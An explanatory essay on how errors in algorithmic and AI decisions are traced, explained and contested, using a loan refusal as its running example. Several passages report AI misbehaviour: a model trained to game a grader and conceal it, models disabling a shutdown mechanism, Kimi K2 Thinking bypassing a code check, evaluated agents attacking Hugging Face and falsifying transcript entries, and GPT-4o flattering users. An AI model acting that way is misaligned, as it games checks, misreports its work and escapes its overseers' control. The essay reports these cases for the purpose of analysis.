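In July 2026, Anthropic published an attempt to find out which parts of a model's internal state it can put into words at all. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer its state at a given word is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the model's final state, at that word and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers J for each layer, and the lens is

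lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *norm* rescales the list, W is the model's table for turning its final state into a score for every word, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that a state like h tends to make the model write sooner or later.

For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three Claude models and 70% in the other two.

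The patterns the lens picks up account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state, but the model's reports seem to depend on them almost entirely. The researchers asked a model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to change the answer by swapping one part of the model's internal representation. Swapping the part the lens picks up put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which is much larger, did so in 5%.

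The model does much of its routine work without using these patterns. In one test, a model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish, so its report about the language no longer matched the language it was using.

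In a second test, a model continued a text with lines of even width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The model had been using the length all along, but not in a form it could report until it was asked. Similarly, when a lender asks a model why it refused a loan, the question may set off a new calculation, and the result won't necessarily describe the calculation that led to the refusal.

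### How much of one refusal these tools can explain

A researcher with access to the loan model's parameters could apply the lens to its layers at the point where it writes "refuse". The lens might show words such as "debt" or "risky", or the applicant's nationality, which the model had not given as a reason. The researcher could then replace the pattern behind one of these words and see whether the decision changed. The result would be strong evidence about one influence on one decision.

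It would still fall far short of explaining the whole refusal. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also doesn't show why the model attends to one part of the text and not another, so they could not say why the model used the person's suggested answer. Gurnee and colleagues call their lens approximate and incomplete. It works best for concepts that the model stores as a single word, so it would work less well for "two missed payments in three years".

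Numbers pose a particular problem for a lender. The lens showed a Claude model working through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, with 21 appearing first, then 42, then 49. A researcher could look for 75, 70 and 50 in the points formula in the same way. But when the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of simple questions, swapping number words had among the smallest effects. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens is reading the wrong place.

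Deleting the officer's remark and running the file again takes less work than inspecting the model's internals, and the lender can do it without access to the parameters. Internal inspection is most valuable when nobody knows what to delete, or when developers have trained the model in a way that conceals the reason. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known quirks of an automated grader and not to disclose this when asked. One quirk was that the grader gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A component representing the grader's quirks was active in all 100 conversations they tried. Suppressing that and related components cut the chance of the model starting such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

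No explanation from the model itself would have revealed this. But the researchers already knew what had gone into the training, and they had a clear guess about the result when they studied the suggested maths answers. Finding an unknown influence on a loan decision would be considerably harder.

### Steps that people can edit

A developer can use the written steps to compute the answer, rather than check whether they match the model's own calculation. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a short program and ordinary software runs it. The program accurately shows how the software reached the answer, but not how the model chose the program. The method doesn't work for questions that can't be written as a program.

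*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the London start-up Conjecture, proposes building AI systems out of steps that people can follow. Such a system would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would reproduce the logical steps of human reasoning, though not the brain itself. They would also minimize computation that nobody understands and keep track of where they use it. Because the system would stay within roughly human abilities, people could predict its limits and rely on laws and institutions designed for humans.

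Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds that users would see the steps in readable language and could edit them to correct errors. Language models would handle only specific, predictable tasks. For the lender, the steps might be:

1. Find the applicant's income and debt in the bank statements.
2. Count the missed payments.
3. Calculate the points.
4. Refuse if the total is below 60.

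A language model would do the first two steps and ordinary software would do the rest. If a loan officer noticed that the second step counted payments the applicant was disputing, the officer could add "leave out disputed payments", and the correction would apply to later applicants too. Nobody would have to retrain the model or guess what was missing from its stated reasons.

However, the steps explain a decision only if each step is itself clear. If the second step read "judge whether the applicant is reliable", a person could follow the whole list and still not know why the applicant failed. The proposal therefore works best where people can already explain how they decide. People can't explain much of their expertise, and Conjecture itself counts a lot of human intuition among the things nobody understands.

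Another objection is that human-like reasoning isn't reliably safe, because people in companies and governments make dangerous decisions by steps that everyone can follow. Conjecture claims only that people have long experience of how human reasoning fails, not that such reasoning is inherently safe. It also accepts that a careless or malicious user could still do great harm with a system that reasons this way.

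Outsiders could do little to judge whether the idea would work. Conjecture withheld most technical details for fear that competitors would use them, and neither of its two descriptions includes a test against an ordinary language model. It also conceded that its approach would be slower, citing the chess program Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero. Companies competing to build the most capable system have little reason to accept that disadvantage. The disadvantage would matter less to the lender, whose decision already consists of a few steps that people wrote down.

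## What it takes to explain an error

To explain an error, the lender first has to decide whether the output is wrong judged by the outcome, the specification, or a legal or moral norm, because each standard calls for a different investigation. Comparing the program with its specification would expose a score of 50 for someone who should have 60, but not a rule that refuses men because of their sex, because that fault is in the specification itself. Outcome errors, such as a loan to someone who then stops paying, sometimes have no cause that anyone could fix.

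### Faulty or only unlucky

Suppose the lender approves 100 people who each have a 90% chance of repaying. About ten will default even if every forecast is sound. One of them may have lost a job. The job loss explains the default, but the lender couldn't have known about it and has nothing to correct.

A lender can't tell from a single default whether its forecast was sound, but it can compare forecasts with outcomes across many loans. If 100 independent borrowers each have a 10% chance of defaulting, the number of defaults typically varies by about √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 around the expected ten, so 13 would be unremarkable. Twenty or more would occur only about once in 500 such groups, and the lender should then look for a fault. It should also check whether the borrowers were independent, since a factory closure could have put many of them out of work at once.

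A good record for the group doesn't mean that every decision in it was sound. If the lender approved one of the 100 after reading somebody else's file, that decision was faulty even if the borrower repays.

### Explaining the output is not enough

The formula fully explains the score of 50 for the applicant whose record wrongly shows a second missed payment. But the explanation would be the same for someone who really missed two payments, so no one can tell from it why this refusal was wrong. A SHAP share of −20 for missed payments has the same limitation.

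An investigator first has to find out why the applicant scored 50 instead of the correct 60. The cause is an entry that wrongly records a missed payment. The investigator then has to find out how the entry got there, and it could have come from almost anywhere in the system.

| Where the cause lies | Example at the lender | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The credit bureau confused two people with the same name | Correct the record and run the case again |
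| Labels (the recorded results in the training data) | The table marks people who repaid late as never having repaid | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Objective | The model predicts what loan officers decided, not who repaid | Retrain it to predict repayment |
| Learned shortcut | The model marks down people who apply at three in the morning | Change only the hour |
| Changed conditions | Interest rates have risen, so the same debt is harder to carry | Compare errors on old and recent cases |
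| Software | The program reads debt in cents as if it were euros | Run cases that someone has worked out by hand |
| Use by people | Officers treat a score meant to prompt a review as final | Have officers review a sample of cases fully |

Apart from learned shortcuts, an investigator can look for all of these without understanding how the model works inside.

### From symptom to cause

Suppose the applicant complains that they missed only one payment. The lender could investigate in four steps:

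1. Reproduce the error. The lender runs the stored file again and gets 50.
2. Vary one factor at a time. Adding €1,000 of income raises the score by 1, as it should. Deleting one of the two missed payments raises it to 60.
3. Locate the cause. The two entries have the same date and amount, but one came from the applicant's bank and the other from the credit bureau. The software stored one missed payment twice.
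4. Confirm that removing the cause removes the error. The lender changes the software to merge duplicates, imports the original reports again and gets 60. It also checks that people who really missed two payments still have two on record.

The second step alone doesn't show that the entry was false, because deleting a missed payment would raise the score by 10 either way. The lender needed the dates and amounts to establish the error.

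Random outputs make the last step harder. If a language model makes a certain mistake in one run out of ten, 20 clean runs after a repair could be luck, because an unrepaired model would produce them about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The developer needs 44 clean runs to bring that chance below 1%.

### Tracing an error to training examples

If the cause lies in the training data, the investigator wants to know which examples taught the model its mistake. The direct test is to delete one example, retrain and see whether the output changes, but a table with 10,000 rows would require 10,000 retrainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

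influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is the case under investigation, and the *loss* L measures how wrong the model is on one case. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter, so it shows how training on z would move the parameters. ∇L(t) gives the same rates for t. The *Hessian*, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves, which determines how much the other examples limit a change in the parameters. A positive result means that giving z more weight would make the model worse at t, though some later papers reverse the sign. Deleting z from n examples changes the loss on t by about −1/n times the result.

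A model with one parameter shows how the estimate works. Ten past borrowers each had two missed payments, and all of them repaid, but a clerk marked one as a defaulter. The model predicts the average of the recorded outcomes, 0.9. With squared error as the loss, H⁻¹ × ∇L(z) for the mistaken row is 0.9. Dividing by the ten examples gives an estimated rise of 0.09 in the prediction if the lender deletes the row. The actual rise is 0.10, because deleting the row leaves nine repayments out of nine.

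Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. They deleted each of the 500 most influential of 55,000 training images in turn and retrained the model each time. The actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. A training image could also make a model worse at recognising another image with the same label, as when one image of a 7 made a model less likely to recognise another 7.

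The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks. A language model's Hessian is also far too large to compute, so programs approximate it. Deleting one example may change nothing if 50 others teach the same mistake.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether the approximations find the right examples anyway. They trained small language models on text with and without the sentences supporting a fact, such as those that mention both Paris and France. If only the model trained on the full text learned the fact, those sentences probably taught it, and a good method should rank them highly. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences were supporting sentences in one collection of text, and at most 26% in another. With one of the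 methods, about two-thirds of the top ten for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names.

The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant pattern (words such as "few" after "there are"). But for words such as "himself", they reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose another method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, but still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem". For now, these methods give a developer a list of examples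 worth reading, many only loosely related to the error.

Confirming that these examples caused a behaviour is harder still. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to pick 2.5% of the examples from a late stage of training, then retrained the models without those examples or with double weight on them. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

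The scores were therefore useful for choosing where to intervene, but they didn't identify a cause in the sense of the fourth step, because removing the examples did not reliably weaken the behaviour. Rewriting the examples can't establish that cause either, since an example that teaches a new behaviour after an edit may not have taught the old one.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. A developer who blames particular data for an error should therefore report results from more than one method.

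### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This was an error by specification, because OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discourages flattery. The update looked like a success by the outcome OpenAI was measuring, because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it.

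*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward (a rating of answers that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

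OpenAI did not require a test for flattery before a release. The results of its other behaviour tests were generally good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the results from users were positive. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

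The rollback is good evidence that the cause lay somewhere in the update, because the earlier version gave more balanced answers. OpenAI only asserts which part of the update was responsible, and it does so cautiously, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and saying that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem. It also says that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

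OpenAI could have tested the explanation by training versions of the model with every combination of the changes. Three changes would need eight versions, and the post reports no such comparison. Testing each change separately, as the company normally does, can miss a joint cause. Suppose a model is unacceptable above 5 points on a flattery scale, and three changes add 2 points each. The model would pass with any one or two of them, but with all three it would reach 6 and fail. Removing any one of them would fix the problem, so if a version without the ratings behaved well, that wouldn't show that the ratings alone were to blame.

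### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the models, so searching the training data would not have revealed the cause. Anthropic had specified that users should get equally good answers whichever hardware handled their request.

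The evidence for its causal claims varies considerably.

| Claim | Evidence in the post-mortem |
|---|---|
| A routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, up to 16% of them in the worst hour | Request counts, and a correction to the routing |
| The wrong servers gave worse answers | Asserted, with no comparison of the same requests on both kinds of server |
| A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | Engineers reversed the change, but the post describes no controlled test |
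| A compiler fault affected the Haiku 3.5 model | Anthropic says it confirmed this, and a small program reproduced the underlying fault |
| The compiler fault affected the Opus 3 model | User reports were "compatible" with it |
| The compiler fault affected Sonnet 4 | Engineers could not reproduce it, but reversed the change as a precaution |

A *compiler* translates code into instructions for a particular chip. The small program is the strongest evidence here because only one factor changed between runs. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's AI chips.

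On 12 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified an effect on Opus 3. In the post-mortem five days later, it said only that there could have been one.

The compiler fault also shows how a correct diagnosis can be incomplete. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so gave different results for which word was most likely. In August they fixed this and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast method for finding the most likely words, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results.

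The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic adds that its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A company that protects users' conversations this way will sometimes need longer to explain an error in them.

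### Inferring a motive

When an agent does something harmful, investigators also want to know whether it misunderstood its task or knowingly acted against the user's wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the first a *mistake* and the second *misalignment*. The same action can fit either, and the post lists ten cases that looked worrying at first but later seemed more harmless. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

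The post recommends treating each possible motive as a hypothesis that makes predictions. The researchers gave a model called Kimi K2 Thinking a small programming task, with an automatic check that blocked it from saving its work until it had fixed many older errors. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check. Its chain of thought often contained remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

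The model bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors unfixed, which counts against the explanation that it had wrongly concluded it shouldn't fix them. The researchers also let the model choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. It did not choose a narrower review after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They concede that this result proves little because the model may have recognised the test.

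Such experiments require a full record of the run and a copy of the files the agent was using. Real incidents are often messier. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

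They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. An earlier article, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the goal as stealing the test solutions.

METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. The material was also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that people did not always catch at first.

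The motive therefore remains an inference from records. It could be tested by telling the agents exactly how the scorer works and seeing whether they stop attempting such attacks. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. However, removing only a few per cent, as Luo and colleagues did, may not settle the question.

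## Contesting and reviewing a single decision

After the cause of an error is found, somebody still has to reopen the refusal before the applicant can get a loan. Suppose one of the two missed payments on the applicant's record belonged to someone else. The correct score is then 60, so the refusal was wrong, and the applicant can ask the lender for three things. One is *rectification*, the correction of false personal data, which is a right under Article 16 of the GDPR.

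| Request | What the applicant says | What the applicant needs | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification | "That payment wasn't mine" | The record, and proof that the entry is false | The record shows one missed payment |
| Contesting | "You should have approved me" | The true data, and their effect on the score | The lender approves the original application |
| Recourse | "How do I get a loan next time?" | The formula, and a change within reach | A later application succeeds, for example with an income of €45,000 |

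A lender that answers a complaint about a wrong refusal with advice on how to get approved leaves the applicant to deal with the mistake. Suppose an applicant has missed one payment, but the lender's record shows two. The lender's software might report that the applicant would have got the loan with one missed payment. The applicant could take this as advice to miss fewer payments, and can recognize it as evidence of a mistake only if they also learn that the record shows two.

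Rectification isn't enough either, because the lender could delete the false entry and leave the refusal in place. A correction also doesn't always change the outcome, since an applicant with a lower income may still fall short of 60 points.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, published in May 2026, concerns what an applicant would have to show before a lender ought to reverse a refusal, judged by the lender's own aims. A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and *epistemically* incorrect if the applicant's true data, properly assessed, put the chance of repayment above the lender's threshold. Refusing someone with very poor finances who would have repaid after winning the lottery is normatively incorrect, but nobody could have known that at the time.

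The paper argues that the usual explanation methods establish neither kind of error. Suppose LIME indicates that more debt raises the score of people like the applicant. If the applicant is right that this is absurd, the model is making a mistake. But the mistake may affect people who owe €7,000, while the score for the applicant, who owes €5,000, is correct. Most models make some mistakes, so an error in scoring similar people is too weak a reason to overturn this refusal.

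Comparing the applicant with a very similar person who got a loan has the same weakness. The lender may have wrongly approved the other person, or decided both cases correctly. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old has the legal capacity to borrow.

According to the paper, three kinds of evidence can be enough:

- **False data.** The applicant proves that an input was wrong and that the true value would have changed the decision.
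- **Overlooked evidence.** The applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model has no field for.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models with an equally good claim to be right would have approved the applicant.

To use the first kind, applicants need to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs, which the paper calls *what-if* access. The loan applicant would change two missed payments to one and see the score rise from 50 to 60. If the lender accepted the correction but still refused the loan, it would have to argue that its own model was unreliable.

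The paper illustrates overlooked evidence by contrasting software with a professor who accuses a student of cheating. The professor can consider handwritten notes or earlier drafts if the student produces them, but a model with a fixed list of features can't use evidence outside that list. The paper proves that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average, and often fewer, when it uses extra information. Real lenders are not ideal, though. If an applicant brings a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, the lender's formula has no rule for how many points to give it. The applicant has to persuade a person, and the two end up negotiating.

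The paper calculates a minimum chance of error when equally good models disagree about an applicant. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting this case wrong. The paper argues that lenders should disclose this split to the people they decide about.

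The split between the models shows that the lender can conclude little about this applicant from its data. That is a good reason to review the refusal more closely, but a weaker reason to reverse it automatically. An applicant could easily misread the figure as a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong, but if refusing was right, the 30 models that would have approved the loan are the mistaken ones.

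The paper also argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. Article 22 lets them express their point of view and contest certain decisions that a computer makes alone. This reading is ambitious, because the article hardly specifies what contesting involves and does not state that a lender must train 100 models to make it possible.

### Enough to reverse, or enough to look again

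In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026), Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to trigger a review. They adopt the second, lower standard, which requires an applicant to show only a serious possibility of error.

By that standard, some counterfactuals are very useful. The Finnish borrower who learned that he would have got his loan if he had been a woman could demand a review on that basis alone, even if a smaller change, such as a slightly higher income, would also have got him the loan. Huang and Grote point out that the features people can change, which matter for recourse, are mostly different from those a lender is forbidden to use, such as race or sex. A single counterfactual therefore can't be expected to support both recourse and a challenge to the decision.

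*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* covers only decisions that are wrong by the lender's own aims, and deliberately excludes discrimination. If women repaid more often than men, a model that used sex could be accurate, and refusing the Finnish borrower might be correct in the paper's sense. He would still have a strong moral and legal case.

The two papers also make different assumptions about the lender. In the May paper, the lender and the applicant both want loans to go to people who will repay, so a sensible lender should welcome good evidence. The paper acknowledges that many real disputes are less friendly, and Huang and Grote start from those disputes. A lender that fears a lawsuit can choose, from many true counterfactuals, the ones that hide its fault, so Huang and Grote want applicants to choose the questions themselves.

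Someone looking for discrimination has to test combinations of features. A model that rejects a non-white woman might still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but approve a white man in otherwise identical circumstances. Three suspect features, each with one alternative value, give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Lenders would have to limit how many questions a person can ask, because with enough answers that person could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help people choose their questions. They concede that this costs money and leave open how much cost is acceptable.

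The papers largely agree about false records. Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would alert her to the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct takes less effort and is more reliable.

Their dispute over counterfactuals is also smaller than it seems. What-if access lets applicants ask for counterfactuals and choose what to change. A counterfactual is much stronger evidence when an applicant compares it with a bank statement than with a hunch about how similar people should fare. The lower standard is better for opening a case, because applicants can rarely prove anything before someone has looked at the file. The stricter standard makes more sense for deciding the case afterwards.

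### An answer that Glenn Rodriguez could not test

In 2016 a parole board in New York refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rebecca Wexler described his case the following year in a New York Times article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*. The program, COMPAS, had given Rodriguez a high risk score, and he discovered that one of the answers on the form used to calculate it was wrong. But the company that made COMPAS treated the program's weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show the board how much the answer had raised his score, and he had no effective way to challenge the refusal.

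Rodriguez had enough evidence to get the mistake corrected but not to contest the decision, because without knowing the weights, a board could always assume the mistake had made little difference. The company could have shown how much it mattered without revealing any weights, by running the form again with the correct answer and reporting both scores.

A lower score would not have guaranteed his release, because the board made the final decision and could have refused him for other reasons. Huang and Grote set such cases aside for this reason. Anyone contesting a decision that a person made with the help of a score has to find out both how the program produced the score and how that person used it.

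### Uber's deactivated drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software blocked some European drivers' accounts, which stopped them from earning through the app. It blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, and drivers with low customer ratings.

In 2020, a French human rights association complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of a group of Uber drivers that grew to 171. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, which Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes as the second-largest under the GDPR. The Dutch authority concluded that Uber had let software alone make decisions with serious consequences, and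 had told drivers too little about it. CNIL's account of the case, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber rejects this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It also called the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. That number covers a single year and leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a weaker claim, that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone.

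Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, says that there is no final court decision yet and that Uber has stopped the violations.

In an earlier case, four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two members of its risk team had to examine other facts before confirming a fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that in three of the four cases Uber had not shown what these employees contributed. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or heard their side. It accepted that a person had really been involved in the fourth case, because Uber had interviewed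 the driver before deciding.

The court called the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, and overturned a lower court that had accepted them. It also ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their general weights, so that drivers could challenge them. In October 2023 another court found that Uber had still not complied for two drivers. ADCU, the union that brought the case, reported the penalty in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

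### What makes a review meaningful

Under the GDPR, a human can review a decision before or after it is made. Review beforehand can take the decision outside the rules on fully automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to claim that a review took place. Review afterwards is a safeguard for someone who objects to an automated decision that the law allows. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, deals mainly with review beforehand in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), but says that most of its advice applies to both.

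Reviewers should consider everything relevant to the decision, including any information the software didn't use. The draft mentions a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. In another example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a supervisor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A loan officer who sees only the three numbers the formula used can check the addition but can't discover that a payment belonged to someone else.

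Reviewers also need real power to disagree. The draft describes a recruiter who finds a candidate short on leadership after an interview, but starts to doubt this because an algorithm gave the candidate's cover letter a 9. The recruiter can point only to experience, and the score looks more objective. Pressure can also come directly from an employer, as in the draft's example of a firm that tells its insurance claims assessors not to decide in the customer's favour too often. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final guidance that July, adds that lack of time or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

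People do not always judge better than AI systems. According to the draft, reviewers bring their own biases, and a request for more information can itself burden the person concerned.

The rate at which officers overrule a lender's software can, on its own, be misleading evidence that their reviews are real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. An officer who finds every error reverses 50 refusals, and so does an officer who picks 50 files at random. Both overrule the software 5% of the time, but the second officer corrects only two or three of the errors on average.

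### Whether reviewers catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. Participants looked at details of New York apartments and a model's estimate of each price, then gave their own estimate. The models used either two features or eight, but produced practically the same estimates. Some participants saw the weight of each feature, and others saw only the model's estimate.

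People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting large mistakes. The model priced one apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspect that participants with more information on the screen paid less attention to the odd combination of rooms.

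This result complicates the case for readable models. The loan formula clearly shows that a missed payment subtracts 10 points, but it doesn't prompt an officer to ask whose payment it was. Readable models can still help people find faults, as they did when doctors spotted the asthma rule by examining the model itself. But a reviewer with one file has to notice that the model doesn't suit that particular case.

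In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of single answers. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together could do better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

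Explanations can make decisions more accurate on average while making them worse for the people a system gets wrong. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, loan officers accept 64 of the right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 16 + 10 = 26 mistakes. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, so they make 8 + 14 = 22 mistakes. The lender makes fewer mistakes overall, but its officers catch only 6 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10.

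Fluent explanations from language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can check an answer against its sources, much as a loan officer can check a decision against a bank statement.

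Expertise and training offer only limited protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six cases with a language model's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The study is small, but it shows that experts can miss errors. It doesn't show whether explanations were to blame, because it didn't compare advice with and without them.

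In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He adds that having a reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the reviewer. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

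His critique is convincing about officials who approve a long series of recommendations, but less convincing about reviews that someone has asked for. Participants in all of these experiments had to discover for themselves that something was wrong. The loan officer who handles a complaint knows which entry the applicant disputes and can compare it with a bank statement. The lender also couldn't drop the officer and rely on the formula, which has no way to take in the information that a payment belonged to someone else.

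Reviewers may also be less swayed by a score when they have plenty of other material, as the university admissions officers in the study by Lee and colleagues did.

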